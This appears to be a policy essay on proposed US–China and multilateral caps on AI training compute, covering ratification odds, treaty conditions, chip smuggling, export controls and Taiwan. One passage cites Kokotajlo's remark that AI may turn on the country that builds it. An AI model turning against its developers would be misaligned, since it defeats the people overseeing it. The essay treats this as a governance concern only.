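*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a draft agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train,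 so the cap would forbid training another like it. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

In the agreement Scher and colleagues describe, the United States and China would be the first two members of an executive council, which could admit others, and the thresholds could change after the agreement took effect. They do not require either government to settle a dispute over trade or Taiwan first, but outside disputes could still affect how the agreement ends. The limits would stay until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The suggested tests include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and "geopolitical destabilization". A government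 that wanted to keep the cap could cite almost any crisis as an example of geopolitical destabilization.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a similar cap and asks how it should end. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with the 150 days required by the 1990 Treaty. He chose four months because the fastest builders needed about that long to build a large AI data centre, so the other parties could respond if an outsider started building one.

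Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not necessarily keep every state in the treaty. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal without one if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a country outside the cap might cause such a change by nearly overtaking the signatories. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, which would be hard to claim if their negotiators had read his paper.

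The third proposal, Plan A, is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July and named Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen among its six authors. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement, *AI 2040*. A contributor explains the scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would find nearly all AI chips, move them into data centres that both could inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but would have little say.

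Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Plan A would look less like a single signed treaty than like Soviet-American cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. A legislature would then have no single treaty to refuse to ratify, but either government could stop cooperating at any time.

Plan A also has no fixed procedure for settling disputes, so either president could bring tariffs or Taiwan into any argument about AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage in which the two presidents "bargain and threaten" over a risky training method, and countries end up banning whatever a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. Plan A deters cheating by letting a rival destroy a country's data centres. The critic objects that governments would hesitate to accept this without first having rules for resolving disagreements.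 Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better idea.

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* itself puts the chance that its proposed deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent.

### Where a condition can sit

Governments that want to tie a compute cap to another dispute can put the condition in the treaty or outside it. That choice affects who can later change the condition and who decides whether the other side has met it.

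| Place | Who can change it | Who judges whether it is met | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | The parties, usually by an amendment they must ratify | Whoever the text names, otherwise each party | Article 31 of the Agreement on Adaptation, which required thirty ratifications |
| Side declaration | The states that adopted it | Each state for itself, unless the declaration names someone | The Final Act |
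| One legislature's ratification terms | That legislature | The legislature or its government | The Duma's law on START II |
| Later practice | The governments that apply it, at any time | The same governments | NATO's communiqués from 2000 onwards |

A condition in the treaty text gives the other side the most certainty, because nobody can add to it alone. But treaties are slow to amend, and AI changes quickly. Negotiators could write the condition into the treaty and let a joint body, such as the council that Scher and colleagues propose, adjust the technical details. If that body has two members and both must agree, however, either can block a finding that the condition has been met. The treaty would need a way to settle the question in that case, such as referring it to inspectors from other countries.

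Such a body would also need competent advisers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China still has no institution clearly empowered to evaluate risks from advanced AI. It describes the American evaluation process as voluntary and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it.

A side declaration is easier to agree on because no parliament has to approve it, but the parties can more easily interpret it differently, as NATO and Russia did with the Final Act. It could work for a compute cap if it listed each step, gave a date and stated whether ratification had to wait until the steps were complete.

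An American condition would most likely appear in the terms of ratification. If a president submitted the cap as a treaty, 34 senators could defeat it, and they might demand a condition on chips in return for their votes. A report on the website of the Senate Banking Committee, published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, attacked chip sales to China and cited warnings from the head of the National Security Agency and the American commander in the Indo-Pacific. China could not negotiate with the senators directly. The president could avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but a successor could drop that more easily than a treaty.

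A condition is worst for the target when it is set through later practice, because the governments that impose it can reword it in each statement. The target then cannot know whether complying today will be enough next year.

### What many parties and long delays do to a cap

A treaty that takes effect only if every party ratifies it can easily fail, even when each party is very likely to ratify. Suppose each of 30 parties has a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 ratify is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent.

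| Parties that must ratify | 98% chance each | 95% chance each | 90% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 4% |

In Finke's scenario, the parties would be NATO's 32 members and China. If the cap needed all 33 to ratify, and each had an independent 98 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of it taking effect would be 51 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently, however. NATO's members held back together, so one decision accounted for 22 missing ratifications, and a change of policy might have brought most of them at once. Reducing the number of parties also doesn't help if a reluctant one must still ratify. If the US Senate has a 40 per cent chance of approving a cap, a treaty between the US and one other country has at most a 40 per cent chance of taking effect.

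Delay matters more for computing power than it did for tanks. Suppose negotiators set the cap at the size of the largest training run on the day they sign, and the largest runs grow fourfold each year. If ratification takes two years, the largest runs will be 4 × 4 = 16 times the cap when it takes effect.

Sevilla and Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Scher and colleagues still cited this figure in late 2025. At the higher rate, training compute would grow 25-fold during a two-year delay. The growth rate may have changed since 2024, so the table includes a slower one.

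| Growth per year | Largest runs after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.7 times the cap | 3 times | 9 times |
| Fourfold | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| Fivefold | 2.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Companies that had already paid for larger data centres would have strong reasons to lobby against the cap, and might hurry to finish big training runs before it took effect.

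The same delay also makes the cap weaker. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ calculations could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. A two-year delay therefore means that developers must give up more, while the cap allows more dangerous models. Negotiators could lower the cap to compensate, but developers would then have to give up even more.

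A long enough delay could make a treaty that only limits training inadequate. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments also have to control who runs it, which requires more intrusive inspections.

### Ways to shorten or avoid the wait

Under matched steps, each side moves a little at a time and can stop if the other does. NATO offered Russia a version of this in 2007, after Russia had announced its suspension of the CFE Treaty. For a compute cap, China and the United States might each declare their large data centres, then admit inspectors on the same day. Scher and colleagues' staged plan likewise starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds the harder limits later. Kokotajlo proposes that the United States go first by regulating its own companies, then invite China to match the rules. He thinks the United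 States would give up less than it seems to, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress and would slow down too.

Provisional application would address the delay most directly. The parties would observe the cap from the day they signed, while their legislatures considered the treaty. The parties to the 1990 Treaty applied it provisionally for almost four months in 1992. This would stop the growth shown in the table above, but it would remove most of the leverage a condition depends on, because the other side would get the cap before meeting the condition. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can also end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. The American president would need authority under existing law to restrict companies' training runs in the meantime.

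Another solution is to let the cap enter into force once a few key states have ratified it, instead of waiting for every signatory as the Adapted Treaty did. It could start with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Two ratifications would therefore be enough at first, but the two governments would have to bring in the others fairly soon.

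Governments can also negotiate separate deals. Scher and colleagues expect different parts of their draft to end up in different agreements, as happened with nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that Washington and Moscow found narrow shared interests during the Cold War, such as preventing accidental nuclear escalation. It cites the Biden–Xi commitment on nuclear launch as a recent example. MacCarthy and Schonander want the present AI dialogue to avoid arms-control-style bargaining altogether. That may suit an exchange of testing methods, but a compute cap cannot stay entirely separate from disputes over chips, because inspectors would have to know where the chips are.

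If a legislature insists on a condition, it can give the condition an expiry date. The Senate might delay its vote for up to six months while China opened its data centres to inspectors, and then vote whether or not China had done so. If training runs grew fourfold a year, the largest would by then be twice the size of the cap. China could wait out the six months, but the Senate could make waiting less tempting by offering something extra for early compliance. Concessions can expire too. China suspended its rare earth measures for only one year, as Tom's Hardware reported, so both governments knew when they would have to discuss them again.

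### Three possible conditions on a US–China cap

| Condition | Closeness to the cap | Clarity of the test | Ability to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China stops chip smuggling | Very close | Good for declared sites and inspections, poor for "no smuggling" | Partial: China can open its data centres but not police every foreign dealer |
| The United States eases export controls | Close | Good if the condition names particular rules | Partial: the president can change rules, but Congress and allies also matter |
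| Either side changes its policy on Taiwan | Distant, apart from the chip factories | Poor | Very low |

Smuggled chips would directly undermine a cap, because nobody could check what they were being used to train. Proving that smuggling has stopped is difficult. Fortune (2025) reported that Washington has pressed Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to watch shipments through their ports more closely. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended checking where chips are but left the details unclear, according to TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025).

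Plan A is optimistic about verification, but even it expects only 98.5 per cent of existing chips to be traced. If the world had 10 million, 150,000 would remain hidden. Plan A estimates that a secret project using these chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so by this estimate a cap could tolerate some smuggling. Scher and colleagues are more worried because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. In either case, nobody could be certain that smuggling had ended completely, so if the United States made that a condition, it could cite the missing chips for as long as it liked. It would do better to ask China for specific actions: declaring all data centres above a certain size, handing over purchase records and admitting inspectors by a fixed date. The United States would have to accept the same conditions, because China will also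 suspect it of hiding chips.

China would be most likely to set a condition about export controls. These concern the same chips as the cap, and if China named a regulation, such as the November rule on renting chips abroad, it could be clear whether the condition had been met. A demand to end "unjustified restrictions" would be much harder to satisfy. The president could repeal a regulation, but Congress could write the same restriction into law. The United States also depends on foreign companies. Fortune lists TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips; ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, which supply chipmaking tools; and SK Hynix in South Korea, which supplies components. If China wanted the tools as well as the chips, other governments would have to agree.

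The two sides could handle smuggling and export controls together through matched steps. As China opened its data centres, the United States could license more chips for use in them. Renting chips would be safer for the United States than selling them, since it could cut off access if China stopped cooperating, but China would like renting less for the same reason.

Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have to start tracking new chips at Taiwan's factories, which make about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan's political status is not closely connected to a cap, and conditions about it would be hard to meet. China's leaders would not offer to give up the option of using force, and China could not prove that it had done so. An American president could not easily end arms sales, because a 1979 law commits the United States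 to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan.

Even without a condition on Taiwan, inspections could raise the question of its status, because someone would have to admit the inspectors. If Taiwan's government did so as a party to the treaty, China would object that Taiwan is not a state. If China claimed the right to give permission, Taiwan and the United States would object. Russia and Georgia had the same problem in Abkhazia after 2008, when they disagreed about who the host was. Negotiators could avoid the question by having TSMC contract with the inspectors as a company, without implying any government's consent, but Taiwan's government would still have to tolerate Chinese auditors in its most valuable factories.

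### Where the comparison with European tanks fails

The most helpful difference between a compute cap and the CFE Treaty is that a cap would have few key parties. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts three American companies that carry out most of the leading training runs and six comparable companies in China. It argues that a rule written now could still hold, whereas tariffs and export controls came too late to work. Two governments can settle a condition faster than thirty can, and can correct a badly worded one. But neither could outvote or isolate the other, and each would be judging its main rival's compliance.

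A cap on computing power would also become harder to accept with every month of delay, because computing power is growing. NATO's members could wait without the Adapted Treaty's ceilings becoming any harder to meet, since they were already well below them.

Another difference is that chips are both what an AI treaty would limit and the most obvious reward for joining it. NATO did not offer Russia tanks in return for leaving Moldova. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, estimated that the American export rule of January 2026 would let China buy up to 850,000 H200 chips. That is enough for some 53,000 clusters of 16, the size above which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. If the United States rewarded China with chips before inspections began, it would add to the stock that inspectors had to find.

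Many researchers doubt comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, the usual model for a compute cap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and collects the objections to it. AI has uses throughout the economy rather than being one kind of military technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the dangers. Kokotajlo adds that AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, may turn on the country that builds it. This gives the leading country a reason for restraint it lacked with nuclear weapons, provided its government believes in the danger.

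Hatz defends the comparison on the narrower ground that it can show which policies are likely to fail, even where the technologies differ. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. In one account she cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the lesson for AI is that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. A cap that required China to stop smuggling while American export controls stayed in place would invite this objection.

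Nuclear arms control also suggests how linkage can bring in a reluctant party. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Countries that regulated advanced AI would share in its benefits, and those that refused would lose access to essential inputs such as chips. Scher and colleagues would offer hesitant countries security and AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where these were not enough. Both proposals are closer to the trade offers in the alliance negotiations Poast studied than to NATO's condition, because a country gains something immediately by joining and loses it by leaving.

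This approach should work better on smaller countries than on China, because smaller countries cannot make their own advanced chips and access is very valuable to them. The critic of Plan A points out that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity, and may not believe that an American lead of about eight months in AI threatens it enough to justify such an intrusive deal. Kokotajlo answers that the side that is behind has more reason to want a deal, and that the United States would want one more if China caught up. But if each government expects to be ahead by the time the cap takes effect, neither will concede much to get it.
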